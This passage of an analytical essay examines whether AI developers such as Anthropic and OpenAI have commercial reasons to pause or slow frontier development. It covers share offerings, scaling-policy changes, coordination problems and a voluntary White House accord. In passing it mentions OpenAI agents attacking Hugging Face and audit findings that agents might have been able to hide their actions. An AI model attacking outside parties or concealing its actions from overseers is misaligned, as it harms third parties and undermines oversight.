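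Amodei has argued for a much longer slowdown than these pauses. In a September essay quoted in Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, he wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave researchers "even an extra year or two" to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability. The pauses are good evidence that companies will interrupt training to repair their security, but weak evidence that a company would accept a year's delay, because repairing a faulty test environment takes far less time than the research Amodei describes.

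### Did accidents cost the companies anything?

Customers do not appear to have punished OpenAI for an accident it admitted in the third quarter of 2026, an attack by its agents on Hugging Face. Its annualised revenue rose 70 per cent that quarter from the previous one, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. Brockman, OpenAI's president, credited a doubling of its business with companies. Sales might have grown even faster without the attack, but any customers who left were too few to show in the revenue figures. Trout's distinction would lead us to expect roughly this when an accident harms strangers.

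Developers can also suffer for one another's accidents. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, even if its own models had not caused the incident (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). This shared risk gives every developer a commercial reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself, because its rivals would bear some of the losses from its accidents.

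Damages could still become important. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Most liability gives developers a reason to withhold or improve a product. If a court made them pay damages for building such a model, even one they never sold, they would also have a reason not to build one.

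Investors have reacted more visibly to talk of slowing down. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, notes that AI shares fell in September after the heads of the leading companies called for slower development. Martin sees this reaction as a strong incentive to keep going, even for leaders who sincerely want to slow down. We would expect share prices to fall if investors thought restraint would be expensive, though other news may have contributed.

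In November, Anthropic's shares opened 34 per cent above their offer price on the day Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment" of its systems. Investors may have liked the promise, expected it to cost the company little, or disbelieved it. The opening price is consistent with all three, and it also reflects everything else investors knew about the company.

### Two share offerings

Anthropic and OpenAI competed to go public, which would raise money to help them move faster, while both called for ways to slow AI development. When Anthropic filed confidential papers in June, analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want to buy into two huge AI offerings at once, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Three days after filing, Anthropic published an essay saying that the world needed a mechanism to slow or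 pause AI development. Less than a week later, OpenAI announced its own filing on the same day that its leaders called for a global body that could help to slow development if necessary. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* gives this sequence.

Anthropic began trading on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, a record. OpenAI has postponed its listing, and the reasons reported for the delay have varied:

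- In June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a higher valuation.
- In September, Altman said that safety concerns would delay the listing. He told Fortune that the company would not rush, according to Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.
- After Anthropic published its prospectus in October, Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that OpenAI planned to wait and see how the market received its rival.
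- On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that investor interest in OpenAI's private fundraising had fallen short of expectations.

Altman's concern about safety may well be sincere, but reports of a financial reason for the same delay appeared three months before he cited safety. Hindustan Times also quotes sceptics who think the high cost of computing gave both companies financial reasons to wait. Postponing a share sale does not delay a company's models, and it may even relieve some of the pressure for quick results, as long as the company can raise money privately.

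### A promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the risks of more capable models. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical essay, describes that version's commitment to pause development if the company's models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this commitment and introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which contain goals that Anthropic publishes and grades itself against.

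Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what the race models predict, since a firm well ahead of its rivals can wait without being overtaken. But Yeni Şafak observes that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed ahead in the market for long, so the new policy may seldom require a pause.

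A pause of the same length would also now put far more money at risk than when Anthropic made the old promise. The company was worth around $4 billion then and, counting staff share awards, about $1.5 trillion at its offer price in November 2026. This is circumstantial evidence that commercial pressure led to the change, though a company may also find that a rule it wrote three years ago no longer fits the technology.

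Anthropic still paused some of its training six months after dropping the promise, but without the promise nobody can count on a pause in advance. A rival that was sure Anthropic would stop at a certain danger level would have less reason to race towards that level.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a different kind of promise, which OpenAI makes in its charter. If another project that shares its values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping. That would end a race between two developers if both accepted that one was ahead and could be trusted. But OpenAI would presumably judge whether a rival qualified, and companies competing for the same customers may find it hard to trust each other.

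### Why no firm wants to slow down alone

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking international cooperation. Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed that development should slow. Altman also matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators early access. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will accept the evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

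Martin describes the companies' position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If that assurance would be enough for both to slow down, their position is closer to the coordination game in the two-firm example. The executives' statements, if true, therefore give more reason for hope than Martin's comparison suggests.

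Anthropic's sales help to explain its reluctance to pause. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for six months while its rivals continued, its newest product would soon be out of date, and it could lose much of that revenue. If they all stopped, customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and each company would keep much more of its revenue.

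Anthropic has enough money to pause. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Hindustan Times puts its proceeds from the share sale at about $79.4 billion. Together these are about three times the $69.8 billion it must pay for purchases and leases within a year, though it has other running costs. Its total commitments of $895 billion would become a problem only if revenue stayed low for years.

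Shareholders cannot easily object either. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) complains that ordinary investors have no say in how the company is run. Anthropic could probably survive a long pause, but might no longer be a leading developer afterwards. Only a delay that let a rival pull ahead would really test Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary.

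Staff can press developers to hold back or to move faster. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying he feared that AI companies were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. He thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing, according to an article from The State of AI. Another employee, Drake Thomas, said he would gladly give up his shares for a 1 per cent better chance of survival. At about the same time, OpenAI's researchers were celebrating their claim to have solved a famous mathematical problem, which they had attempted after hearing rumours that Anthropic had solved it.

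Even companies that trust each other may worry that an agreement to pause would bring an antitrust case. American antitrust law exists to keep firms competing, and such an agreement could look like a deal to restrict output. Felstead argues that this worry may deter developers from working together on safety, even if it is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators to clarify what kinds of coordination they would allow. Felstead suggests that official guidance or new legislation could protect responsible agreements, including agreements to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold.

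### The White House Accord

President Trump has shown little interest in a limit on the pace of AI development that would apply to all developers. When the executives called for slower development, he told reporters that "negative forces" were behind the warnings and that the things they described would not happen. Fear of strict federal rules is therefore a weaker explanation for the September pause, though the companies could still have feared action by Congress, individual states or a later president.

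On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

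These measures concern how a company checks its own work. They do not limit how quickly the company makes its models more capable, how much compute it uses or how dangerous a model it may build. Developers that did not sign, including the Chinese companies behind some of the strongest open-weight models, have made no commitment.

External auditors could still be useful. METR and Redwood found weaknesses at OpenAI that might have let agents hide what they were doing, and other companies may have similar ones. A joint slowdown would need inspectors, and auditors could fill that role, but the companies would first have to agree on a slower pace. Under the accord, an auditor who finds a company's safeguards inadequate can advise it to stop training, but the company decides whether to do so.
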